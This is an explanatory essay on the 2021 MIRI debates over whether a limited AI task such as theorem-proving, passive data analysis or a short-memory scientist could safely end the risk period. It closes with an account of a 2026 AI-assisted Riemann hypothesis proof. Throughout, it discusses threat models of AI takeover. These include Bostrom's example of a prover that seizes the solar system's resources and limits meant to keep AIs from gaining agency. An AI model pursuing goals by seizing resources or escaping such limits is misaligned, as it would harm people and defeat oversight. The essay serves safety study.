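# Weaker tasks proposed for AI in the 2021 MIRI conversations, and why Yudkowsky and Soares rejected them

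## The 2021 conversations and what a proposal had to achieve

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of written debates about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and perform about as wide a range of tasks as humans can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, organised them and published the logs between November 2021 and early 2022. They deal with the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue what its makers intend, or at least not kill people. Much of the debate concerned a situation in which several groups will soon be able to build an AI that could destroy the world, and the first careful group to get there needs some way to stop the others. The participants disagreed about whether a limited and fairly safe use of AI could provide one.

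Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo did most of the talking on this point. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought alignment was extremely difficult and expected the limited uses to fail. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, was unsure how hard the problem would be, but thought the evidence of the previous decade suggested it would be easier. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, moderated and wrote long notes explaining Yudkowsky's side. The researchers Carl Shulman and Beth Barnes and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn mostly left comments on documents. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, debated Yudkowsky about the pace of AI progress, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind took up the argument with him in November.

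Ngo and Yudkowsky talked on Discord on 5, 8 and 14 September 2021. The first two sessions each lasted more than three hours. Between sessions, Ngo and Soares wrote summaries in shared documents, and Yudkowsky corrected them in the margins. MIRI's index to the series describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". People typed their messages in real time and sometimes withdrew them a few minutes later. Ngo said on the first day that his intuitions about which uses of AI would suffice were not very specific.

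Yudkowsky also asked readers not to report any one point as his main or key argument, because he had tailored what he said to Ngo's questions and would have told someone else different things. Shah's draft summary began with Yudkowsky's "main argument"; the version in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) has "His argument in this dialogue" instead. A related correction came up repeatedly. When Ngo wrote that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that this was a declaration of surrender, and that he meant they were not on course to be good enough. He said that his model of intelligence ruled out very little, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, one could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He was pessimistic about what people would work out in time, on the first try, with the methods they were likely to have.

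### The opening argument

Ngo began his first session with Yudkowsky by asking which kinds of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky answered with an argument about timing.

Yudkowsky expected that AGI would at some point become possible, and that it would then become possible to scale it to dangerously superhuman levels, for example by running the same program for more steps on more chips. In the best case, where people have already overcome many of the social difficulties, only a very few actors have AGI for the first 3 months to 2 years, and they can still all decide not to scale it up. After that, too many actors have the code, and the world ends if any one of them scales it up. For humanity to survive, somebody has to use that initial period to do something that prevents this outcome. The act must also require an AGI, because otherwise people could do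 it now, and Yudkowsky knew of no such act within human reach.

He called an action of this kind a pivotal act. Soares spoke of ending the acute risk period, when some group could at any moment build or scale up an AI that destroys the world. On this argument, the goal is to find the least dangerous and most easily aligned task that is still powerful enough to end that period, and then to align an AGI well enough to carry it out without killing everybody. Ngo accepted the framing for the sake of discussion, though he remarked that it assumes doom is the default outcome.

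The window of 3 months to 2 years rests on Yudkowsky's picture of how AGI would spread, which he described in a separate chat with anonymous invitees, also in early September 2021. He guessed that DeepMind would build AGI first. If nobody stole the code at once, another company would follow within a year, and if that company were Anthropic, he could imagine it holding back as well. Two years on, the technology would be reaching Facebook's AI lab, home hobbyists and intelligence agencies that copy code from one another, and he did not see how the world could survive past that point. His argument requires only that the number of holders grow faster than the leaders can learn to align something powerful, whichever companies they are. The length of the window matters more, and he did not calculate it. If the leaders had ten years, a number of slower remedies would start to look adequate.

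One of the anonymous participants objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination, because humanity could simply agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was technical given any remotely plausible level of coordination. A handful of cooperating projects, or even of major governments unwilling to start nuclear wars over AGI, could not stop somebody else from building it a little later, he said, because they could not align a strong enough system in the time available. He softened his tone in a preface to the published chat, after Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, reminded him that gloom about coordination can be self-fulfilling. Yudkowsky granted that some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world, but he was gloomy about the stage after the technology had spread beyond such people.

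To show roughly how much power a pivotal act needs, Yudkowsky used the example of building self-replicating molecular machines that operate in the open air and using them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which modern AI runs. He said that he did not plan to do this because it would require far too much alignment work, and that he had something easier to align in mind, which he did not name. He also meant the example to illustrate that any act this powerful would be far outside what politics currently treats as acceptable.

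### Three questions for any gentler task

Anyone who proposed a weaker task for AI in effect had to answer three questions about it, and Yudkowsky asked each of them at some point in autumn 2021.

On the first day, Ngo described ways in which training might leave an AI weaker in useful ways. For instance, an AI that never benefits from a long attention span during training might never develop one. Yudkowsky thought some such limits were worth having, but he asked what people would then do with the weakened AI. He said he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock could save the world. His point was that a safe AI would also have to be capable enough to do that.

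An AI capable of the proposed task had to be safe to run as a whole system, including any abilities it gained in training that nobody asked for. Yudkowsky did not think that leaving the execution to humans would make it safe, because he thought much of the danger was in a sufficiently powerful plan itself, whoever carried it out.

In the November exchange with Shah, Yudkowsky said his usual response to proposals for doing something weak with AGI was "Oh how about we start on that right now using humans, then". If the work is worth doing and humans can do it, someone should be paying for it today. If nobody can spend the money usefully, he argued, then nobody can assemble the data to train a narrow AI to do the task either. This argument works well against tasks that are pointless at any scale, but it is less decisive against tasks that people can do, though never in the quantity or at the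 speed that a two-year window demands.

The questions are awkward mainly when they must all be answered about the same machine. Yudkowsky complained to Shah that optimistic proposals stay abstract so that nobody has to do this. In his account, a proposer who is asked how powerful the helpful AI is imagines it handing over recipes for protein factories that build nanotechnology, but when asked how safe it is, imagines it giving a mathematician a hint. Shah did not accept this as a description of his own thinking. He said he had the same experience with stories of catastrophe, which he thought became vague about how anyone built the superintelligence and why it came out so badly misaligned.

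A task could still pass if some AI could be far better than people at it while being too limited in other ways to take over. Shah thought there was a real chance that imperfect precautions would keep working up to the level of intelligence that a pivotal act needs. Much therefore depends on which abilities an AI gains together, which Yudkowsky described in two ways that recur with every candidate task.

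### Shallow and deep patterns

The 2021 example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released the year before. Yudkowsky described it as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", by which he meant regularities that work near the training data but do not add up to general reasoning. Scott Alexander, who wrote up the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the example that a model can predict "squared" after "e equals m c" without any deep understanding of relativity. When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject later in the series, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 had real breadth, more than many people have, but said this did not make up for its lack of depth.

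Deep problem-solving patterns are general methods of reasoning that a system learns on one task and can apply to very different ones. Yudkowsky thought they include searching for actions that lead to a chosen outcome, which he called consequentialism (unrelated here to the moral theory). He argued, roughly, that training would find these patterns because a hard problem breaks into many subproblems, and it is often easier to solve them all with a few overlapping patterns that fit together than to solve each with its own trick. A search process such as gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, is therefore liable to find the shared patterns first. In his view, these patterns generalise widely because they are simple relative to the system that contains them. In his 14 September conversation with Ngo, he gave the human brain as an example of something large whose underlying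 coherence is simple.

The distinction matters for the first two of the three questions. Soares wrote that he expected shallow systems would neither save nor destroy the world. He expected a "phase shift" once AIs could make deep plans, and he thought the real alignment problems would come after it. He also admitted that GPT had surprised him and that shallow memorisation might keep doing so.

Ngo doubted that there was any such break. He argued for a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (Ngo, 2021), which he circulated on 25 September and MIRI posted in December. To memorise more and more patterns, he argued, a system has to start representing them abstractly and inferring some parts from others, and when the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of that world. He thought this fitted the record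 of deep learning better than Yudkowsky's view did, but said he had come to believe it only after seeing the GPT models. Yudkowsky agreed about abstraction but denied that it followed that GPT-like architectures could keep going until they reached human depth. Shah leaned towards Ngo's view and expected heuristics to become less shallow gradually.

"Shallow" is hard to measure, which makes it a poor term for a prediction. On the first day the two did arrive at a rough test, which was to give the system a problem slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Yudkowsky began to give the example that GPT-4, which did not yet exist, might learn to multiply 27 by 18 and still be unable to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He stopped halfway because Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown that the two problems are very close together.

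### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky also used a comparison with driving. Suppose someone wants an AI that is excellent at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, and trains it only on red cars. This will not work, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. A red-car driver that truly can't drive blue cars is possible in principle, but Yudkowsky claimed that the first red-car driver gradient descent finds will probably drive both. One could instead try to build a system that can drive blue cars and refuses to. That is an alignment problem, and leaving blue cars out of the training does not solve it.

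The red car stands for whatever useful task someone has proposed, and the blue car stands for taking over the world. Theorem-proving and chemistry do not look much like taking over the world, but Yudkowsky argued that people who do not know what two abilities share will predictably overestimate how separate they are. Part of his evidence came from a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to need separate training in many domains. Yudkowsky answered that humans design cars without a part of the brain for car design. GPT-3 later turned out to generalise more, with a simpler architecture, than even he had been arguing for.

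He applied the point to manual work as well, writing that by default there is a deep connection between chipping flint handaxes and taking over the world, if one happens to learn handaxe-chipping in a very general way.

Ngo agreed that GPT-3 supported Yudkowsky over Hanson, but said it also counted somewhat against Yudkowsky, because it did a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals. He suggested that people also have a bias in the other direction, lumping human abilities together when they do not know how those abilities work. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who knows nothing about eyes, ears or the separate brain areas behind them, and so is too quick to assume that any mind that sees must also hear. The red-and-blue analogy therefore shows what the disagreement is about but does not settle it for any given task. Judging how closely two abilities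 are related requires knowledge of those abilities, and Yudkowsky said that he had not found a way to convey what he thought he knew about them.

### Ngo's case for capable but less agentic AI

Ngo argued that before AIs become strongly superhuman at seeking power, they will probably already be strongly superhuman at understanding the world and able to do some very important tasks, such as alignment research. These earlier systems would lack "agency", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. He did not deny that agency arises at some level of intelligence, but he thought that level was likely well above human intelligence, and that people could use AIs that fall in between.

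His main reason was that intelligence and a drive for power need not go together, although humans have both. Human brains evolved in a harsh physical environment and in societies that rewarded those who gained power, with hardly any selection for doing science. He also pointed to what he called the genetic bottleneck. Genes pass on very little knowledge, so each person has to learn about the world afresh, and this pushed humans towards general, goal-driven learning. All these pressures are much weaker for an AI trained on mathematics or science. Yudkowsky accepted the bottleneck as a valid difference between humans and neural networks.

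The record of AI up to 2021 also supported Ngo's view. Programs had mastered chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding while remaining far less general than people had expected. Alexander recalled that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had speculated in 1979 that a machine able to beat the best human chess players might also be able to give up chess for philosophy. Ngo expected the pattern to hold until after AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

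He expected catastrophe to come mostly from one kind of training, in which an AI is rewarded for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. He thought this was a long way off, because feedback on long-term goals is slow and good artificial environments are hard to build. He expected training on bounded tasks to have changed the world a good deal by then. Yudkowsky doubted that building environments would slow anyone down, since posing a hard problem is generally easier than solving it. He agreed that there were years left, "plural", but warned that people tend to say so right up until the thing happens.

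He also had a reply to the argument from evolution. Natural selection rewarded things like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet humans with the same genes went on to build nuclear power plants and fly into space, which selection had never rewarded. On this account, general ability can be a by-product of selection for something much narrower, so an AI could learn to understand and manipulate people even if its training never rewarded that. Ngo answered that this happened only because humans have to learn new goals in every generation, which is the same bottleneck as before, and they left the argument there.

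Ngo used the comparison with chimpanzees to support his side. Human and chimp brains are very similar and the two lines split recently, so he thought a major change in the underlying algorithms was unlikely. He attributed the gap to bigger brains, small adaptations of motivation and attention that make people good at learning from one another, and a rich culture to learn from. AIs have that culture in their training data from the start, so he did not expect them to make a similar leap later. Shulman pointed out in the margin that other leaps are possible. For example, cutting the error rate per step in long chains of reasoning could bring disproportionate gains in engineering, strategy and persuasion. Yudkowsky said he had a more detailed picture of what current systems lacked but would not publish it, because a correct list of the missing parts would help people build AGI. That policy is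 coherent, but it left Ngo and readers of the logs unable to check the picture.

By 14 September, Soares thought that one of the key disagreements was whether "non-scary cognition" could end the acute risk period, or would at least last long enough for people to study it and learn to align what came next. The answer might differ from task to task. Ngo had begun with theorem-proving because it seemed to him the clearer case.

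## Proving mathematical theorems

In the first session, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that he would be extremely interested if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to humans. He did not think this would end the danger, and he did not know how to build such an AI without killing everybody, but he said this line of research would "immediately trump everything else". Later that day he said much the same about any pivotal act that needed only extraordinary feats of pattern recognition.

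### A prover without goals

Ngo imagined training a theorem-proving AI by having one system set problems and another learn to solve them. He thought the solver could, by default, become far better than any human at this while having no goals about the world outside mathematics. Yudkowsky answered that this underestimated how much mathematical ability overlaps with other abilities, since people prove theorems with reasoning they also apply to tools and to one another.

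He then described a case in which he agreed with Ngo. The ABC conjecture is a statement in number theory about the prime factors of three whole numbers, two of which add up to the third. Yudkowsky supposed that a proof was only slightly beyond human reach, and that aliens had promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof. In that world, he said, people could plausibly reach safety by building a shallow mind that practises on its own and memorises a vast number of patterns from mathematical proofs. It would never abstract mathematics as deeply as humans do, but the breadth of its memory and the depth of its search might be enough to find the proof. He was not sure this would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out.

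Yudkowsky said that human mathematics is very much about goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and that a system like GPT-3 would not supply that direction by itself. He suggested adding an outer search program like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. A neural network would suggest promising next steps and estimate how well a partial proof is going, while an ordinary program written by people would decide which branches to explore. The neural network, which nobody can inspect, would then only recognise patterns. Yudkowsky thought the outer program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself, so a superhuman prover without agency could plausibly be much easier to build than other superhuman systems, though he added that this might turn out to be wrong.

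Just after the ABC example, Ngo said he was picturing a different system, one that understands mathematics more deeply than humans do but perhaps understands nothing else, or only some sciences. Yudkowsky's concession did not extend to such a system. He thought that an AGI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on domains like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, provided Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He thought that skill at proving theorems could still generalize to taking over the world, as in the red-car example, but plausibly at a higher level of ability than skill at other tasks would, especially if the builders kept the search separate from the network. He warned that separating them was not a general way to make AI safe.

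Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a prover that does have goals, an example retold in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware to get more computing power for the proof. The goal is purely mathematical, and the harm comes from how the system pursues it. Limiting an AI to mathematics therefore helps only if it also limits how the AI works, which Yudkowsky's shallow design was meant to do.

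### What a proof checker does

In a machine-checkable proof, every line follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules, and a short program can apply each rule. Arithmetic provides a tiny example. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 2 is S(S(0)) and 4 is S(S(S(S(0)))). Two rules define addition:

- Rule A: n + 0 = n
- Rule B: n + S(m) = S(n + m)

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 takes three steps:

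1. S(S(0)) + S(S(0)) = S( S(S(0)) + S(0) ), by rule B
2. S( S(S(0)) + S(0) ) = S(S( S(S(0)) + 0 )), by rule B
3. S(S( S(S(0)) + 0 )) = S(S(S(S(0)))), by rule A

The checker only compares the shape of each line with the rule beside it. If the prover writes 5 at the end instead of 4, the last line no longer fits rule A and the checker rejects the proof. Statements about infinitely many numbers need further rules, such as induction, but checking them is just as mechanical.

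This is why nobody has to trust the prover. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote in *Prediction* (2025) that it does not matter if language models hallucinate nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the AI try again. The same holds for an AI that is trying to deceive people. If the proof passes, the theorem is true, whatever the AI's motive for writing it.

People do have to trust the checker. In Lean, the language that mathematicians now mostly use to check proofs, a small piece of code called the kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

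People also have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Mathematicians reduce this work by separating the statement from the proof. For example, Reservoir, the public index of Lean packages, lists a proof of Sendov's conjecture, which concerns the zeros of polynomials. The conjecture's statement is in an 87-line file that uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. A reader can learn what the package proves from that file alone.

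A valid proof is no evidence that running the prover was safe, because an AI that can produce one may also be able to do other things with its computer while it works. Under Yudkowsky's condition about not explaining the theorems to humans, people in the bargain with the aliens run the checker and pass on the file, and nobody has to read or believe anything the AI wrote for them. Ngo later guessed that science was thornier because humans must judge the answers, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor.

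### Trying to state safety as a theorem

In the ABC example, the proof helps only because aliens save the world in exchange for it. Without the aliens, the theorem itself has to be useful, and the natural candidate is a theorem that some powerful AI is safe.

The Riemann hypothesis is an example of a statement that has a formal version. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function ζ, which help mathematicians estimate how many primes there are up to a given size. It can be written in one line: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Every term in that line has an exact definition. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll added the formal statement to Mathlib before anybody had a proof (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025).

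A first attempt to state "this AI will not harm people" formally might be that for every starting state w in W and every time t up to T, no person in F(P, w, t) has come to harm because of P. Here P is the AI, W is the set of situations in which people might switch it on, and F(P, w, t) is the state of the world at time t if P starts running in w.

- P is the easiest term to define, since a trained model is a finite list of numbers together with the code that runs it. The definition still has to cover the chips, the network connection, and any copies or successors that P creates.
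- W has to include the real world, which nobody can write down exactly. A set broad enough to be sure of including it also contains situations in which a cable is loose or a criminal is typing the instructions.
- F requires a law that takes each state of the world to later ones. Physics has equations for this, but nobody can solve them for a city, let alone for how its inhabitants would react to what P tells them. With a simplified model in place of F, a proof may be feasible, but then it is a proof about the model.
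- "Person" does not occur in physics. A formal definition would have to sort every possible arrangement of atoms into those that contain a person and those that do not.
- "Harm because of P" requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and so a second use of F, with P switched off. It also requires a decision about surgery, lost jobs and well-meant lies.

Replacing the difficult terms with easy ones can yield a theorem that is provable but doesn't rule out the danger. A theorem that P never sends more than a thousand bytes a day may well be provable, but a thousand bytes is enough for a dangerous set of instructions. If "harm" is defined as somebody's heart stopping, P can satisfy the theorem by keeping everyone permanently sedated. The checker would accept a proof in either case. In a newspaper report reproduced in the Off the Kuff blog post *Has the Riemann Hypothesis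 been solved?*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard warned that one has to be a little careful that a Lean verification proves the thing one wants. Experts in number theory can compare the formal statement with a textbook, but there is no textbook definition of harm to use for the same check.

Even if somebody found the right definitions and proved the theorem for P, another group could still run a different program, and the acute risk period would continue. To end it, either P would have to stop the other groups, or governments persuaded by the proof would have to do so.

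On 5 September, Yudkowsky said that every task he could think of that would save the world looked much more problematic than theorem-proving. On 25 September, he wrote in the margin of Ngo's write-up that proving the Riemann hypothesis was a different order of problem from designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make. He added that it was "no coincidence" that only the nanomachinery had a path to pivotal impact.

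Ngo raised mathematics only as a way into discussing AIs that solve scientific problems, including alignment. He never claimed that proving a theorem would end the risk period. Yudkowsky said he saw a huge distance between outputting proofs and solving alignment, and could not explain well why Ngo thought the first would tell them much about the second. No one really defended theorem-proving as a plan, but it was more useful as a test of how much general intelligence an AI needs before it becomes superhuman at something difficult.

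### How close mathematics is to general intelligence

Ngo expected superhuman theorem-provers well before AGI, and supposed in his write-up that Yudkowsky did not. Yudkowsky responded "Eh?" in the margin and wrote that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", adding that this had come up in his recent debate with Christiano. He meant that such a proof would not surprise him, which is weaker than predicting one, and he did not say how long before the end of the world it might come.

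On Soares's model, "good" versions of theorem-proving and programming were "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already". He wrote this in a response to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and Yudkowsky used the response as a preface to the chat with anonymous invitees. In it, Soares put the odds of AGI by 2070 at about 85%, partly because people could no longer name many concrete things that AI was unable to do. Theorem-proving and programming that is actually good were two they might still name.

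Yudkowsky raised the possibility that an AI built only to do mathematics would also be able to do science. Scientists have to infer the hidden causes of what they observe. He thought that humans use the same kind of inference when they do mathematics, and that it might be inseparable from mathematics.

Later in the series, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for an experiment that would separate their views. Ngo asked about a future GPT that could hold a reasonable position against a professor of economics. Yudkowsky asked whether it would be repeating points from the internet or making good ones that no professor had made. He thought repeating points would not give it any ability to do science. Ngo objected that new points were a very high bar and hard to verify.

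Ngo's difficulty mostly doesn't arise in mathematics. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which has been unproven since 1859, it could not have copied the proof, and a checker could confirm that the proof was right.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 2026

The first result came in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August Anthropic published a new result on the zeros of the zeta function. Someone had asked Claude about the Riemann hypothesis, and it could not resolve the hypothesis but found the new result as a by-product. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and a month later it released 706 significant results at once, as Understanding AI recounts. On 20 November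 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude.

Alpöge's statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge steered towards combining two ideas that had already worked together in a simpler setting, and Claude continued from there until it had far outpaced him. He gives the example of an older argument by Stepanov, which settles an analogous problem by counting zeros with their multiplicity. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, so Claude proposed imitating it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. In a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude made the chain √X links long. Alpöge expected this one line to make fellow mathematicians fall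 out of their chairs.

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof took about six weeks of work and consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib confirmed it the next day. Their statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The verifiers ran the checks on an inert export so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two further tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

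No human yet fully understands the argument, including Alpöge. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that one does not fully understand. One team has since compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. Mathematicians had produced enormous proofs before, but they had written those themselves. Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* put the classification of the finite simple groups at 15,000 pages.

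This closely resembles the ABC example. An AI produced a machine-readable proof of a famous conjecture, and people accepted it within a day without needing anyone to explain it to them. However, there were no aliens, and the only reward on offer was the Clay Institute's prize, which the institute has not decided whether to pay. Every group that could build a dangerous AI before 20 November could still build one afterwards, so Yudkowsky's remark that the Riemann hypothesis had no path to pivotal impact has held up so far. His remark that he was fine with an AI proving it before the world ends has also held up, but it ruled out very little.

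Ngo was right that AI would do superhuman mathematics before any catastrophe. It is harder to say whether it did so while still far from AGI. Understanding AI takes seriously the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would fit Ngo's view well. But the prover, Claude, is a general-purpose model that also holds conversations and writes software, not the narrow system that either man had described. Its mathematical ability came with many others, as Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected. This is weaker evidence for their view than it looks, because AI companies set out to build general models, and a narrow prover might have worked as well if someone had put the same effort into it.

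The result poses a problem for the idea of shallow patterns. Terence Tao had said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unlinked areas. The chain of theta lifts is hard to describe as memorised regularities plus search. If it is shallow anyway, shallow learning can achieve much more than Yudkowsky suggested in 2021, and Ngo's continuous spectrum looks more plausible. If Claude has instead learned deep patterns, then an AI can have them, at least in mathematics, and still do useful work under a person's direction without immediate disaster. The second reading seems more likely. Two weeks is too short to test Soares's "hair's breadth", which has no date attached, but the claim would look wrong if models stayed brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at most other things for many years.

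The proof alarmed Yudkowsky. He wrote in November 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that may reach it. He argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

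In 2021 he had picked out theorem-proving as a task from which dangerous abilities would spread relatively slowly. That is compatible with his 2026 position, because he was talking about a carefully shallow architecture in 2021 and about a general model in 2026. But the two positions reveal a drawback of theorem-proving that neither man raised in September 2021. A proof checker means people don't have to trust the prover, but it can also mark millions of attempts automatically and almost without error, which makes mathematics one of the easiest subjects in which to train an AI to superhuman level. It is unclear how far that training carries over to things that are hard to test, such as political strategy.

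There was also very little warning. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days earlier. A plan that relies on noticing when AI reaches some level of ability and then acting would have had about six weeks in this case.

### Proofs about AI systems and software

Once AI can find proofs this difficult, the hard part is finding a statement worth proving. Some researchers wanted to base AI safety on proofs well before the provers were good enough. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* that people should build AGIs that provably satisfy human-specified requirements, and that no other path guarantees control. A year later David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their scheme combines a world model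 that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The scheme requires someone to write down the missing definitions. The world model replaces W and F in the attempted theorem above, and the specification replaces "harm". The guarantee is then only as good as the model. If the model leaves out some way the AI's messages influence their readers, the AI may still be dangerous even though the proof is valid. The provers of 2026 help greatly with the verifier. An AI could also draft the world model and the specification, but people would have to judge whether they fit the real world, and a proof checker can't help with that.

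Software is the area where this approach already works, because programmers can often say exactly what a program should do. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a compiler from 2005 with a proof of correctness. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a chip, and the proof guarantees that the translation preserves the program's behaviour, including any flaws in the original program.

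Kleppmann expects AI to make such proofs vastly cheaper, and would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handcrafted code without one. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more cautious. It recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, though even these would take considerable resources, and using other defences for larger programs. It also asks for better benchmarks for writing specifications, a task that a checker cannot do.

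Verified software could affect the acute risk period by making the leading company's code harder to steal, which might lengthen Yudkowsky's window somewhat. His usual objection, that people could start the work today without AI, has limited force here because they started decades ago and have verified only a small fraction of the software that matters. More software proofs would be worth having even if they added only a few months, but they would not stop an employee from stealing a copy or a competitor from training its own dangerous model.

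## Doing science or engineering with a narrow system

An AI that does science looks like a better candidate for ending the acute risk period than one that proves theorems, because a scientific result can become a technology, while a theorem would leave other AI projects unaffected. Ngo suggested this alternative on 5 September, describing alignment as one particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky replied that alignment was not a scientific problem, except in the sense that it has some science in it. They set that disagreement aside and discussed science in general, and three days later the design of molecular machines.

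### What science requires beyond proof

Yudkowsky considered science much more problematic than theorem-proving because, as Ngo had guessed, humans have to judge the results. A human reader can miss a mistake or deception that a proof checker would reject.

Yudkowsky added that an AI doing science has to form hypotheses about the real world, whereas a theorem-prover can work without representing the world. On many views of science, the AI also has to design experiments. When two theories explain the existing measurements equally well, a useful experiment is an arrangement of equipment that will give different readings depending on which theory is true. Finding such an arrangement means searching through possible actions for one with particular consequences, and Yudkowsky expected this sort of search to carry over to other goals by default.

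Ngo saw these as matters of degree, ranging from physics that is barely separable from mathematics to humans running around in physical bodies. He added that good science seems to take much less influence over the world than running a company does. Yudkowsky answered that the amount matters less than the facilities needed to have any of it. Anyone who could make a single mRNA vaccine in the 16th century, he said, could make millions without much more trouble. Ngo still thought an AI could have a little of the ability to reason about its effects, depending on its training data, but said he did not expect Yudkowsky to agree.

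Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about self-knowledge. Ngo thought an AI could solve scientific problems with very little idea that it was an AI or that people were training it. He argued that self-modelling is built deeply into almost every organism, so training was unlikely to produce it without strong pressure towards it. Yudkowsky granted that science might not strictly require a self-model, but he worried that builders would end up with a system very close to having one, which could then acquire it by accident if it was even slightly useful. Whether a self-model could arise by accident hardly matters any more for the main commercial models, because companies deliberately train them to describe themselves as AIs.

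### Data from a particle collider

Ngo's safest version was an AI scientist that only reads. He said that the sights and sounds an AI receives while steering a body are very different from a file with the latest results of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. He thought people could plausibly train an AI scientist on data closer to the file.

Yudkowsky accepted this as an improvement. He said an AI that studies only observations it had no part in causing would be more dangerous than one doing mathematics, but maybe less dangerous than an active scientist. Training might still produce an active scientist, if that happened to be a simple internal solution to something. He also knew of no pivotal act that uses only the ability to analyse other people's data, and Ngo did not offer one.

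AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, comes fairly close to this proposal. DeepMind trained it on well over a hundred thousand protein structures that biologists had determined in laboratories over decades, and the program ran no experiments itself. It is about as successful as a passive scientist could be, and it has done nothing to stop anyone from building AGI. Another dataset might have more strategic value, but it is hard to think of one whose analysis alone would be enough. People would have to build something with the findings, which would again require experiments.

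### A scientist with a short memory

Ngo also described an agent trained to do experiments lasting a few hours or days. It becomes very good at understanding the results, but if it runs for a week or a month, it forgets what it is doing, much as GPT-3 lost coherence in long texts. Ngo explained that long-term memory is a specific skill the agent was never trained in. The agent could still reason in very general and powerful ways in the short term.

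Yudkowsky's own list of tactics for making a pivotal act less dangerous included a similar measure: limit the attention window, meaning how much earlier material the model can take into account at once, then widen it slowly and stop as soon as the model solves the problem. He did not think all such tactics together would make the problem safe. A limited window fails, for example, if the data inside it carries information about earlier events. An agent that can look back only one day might still read the laboratory notebook it wrote last week.

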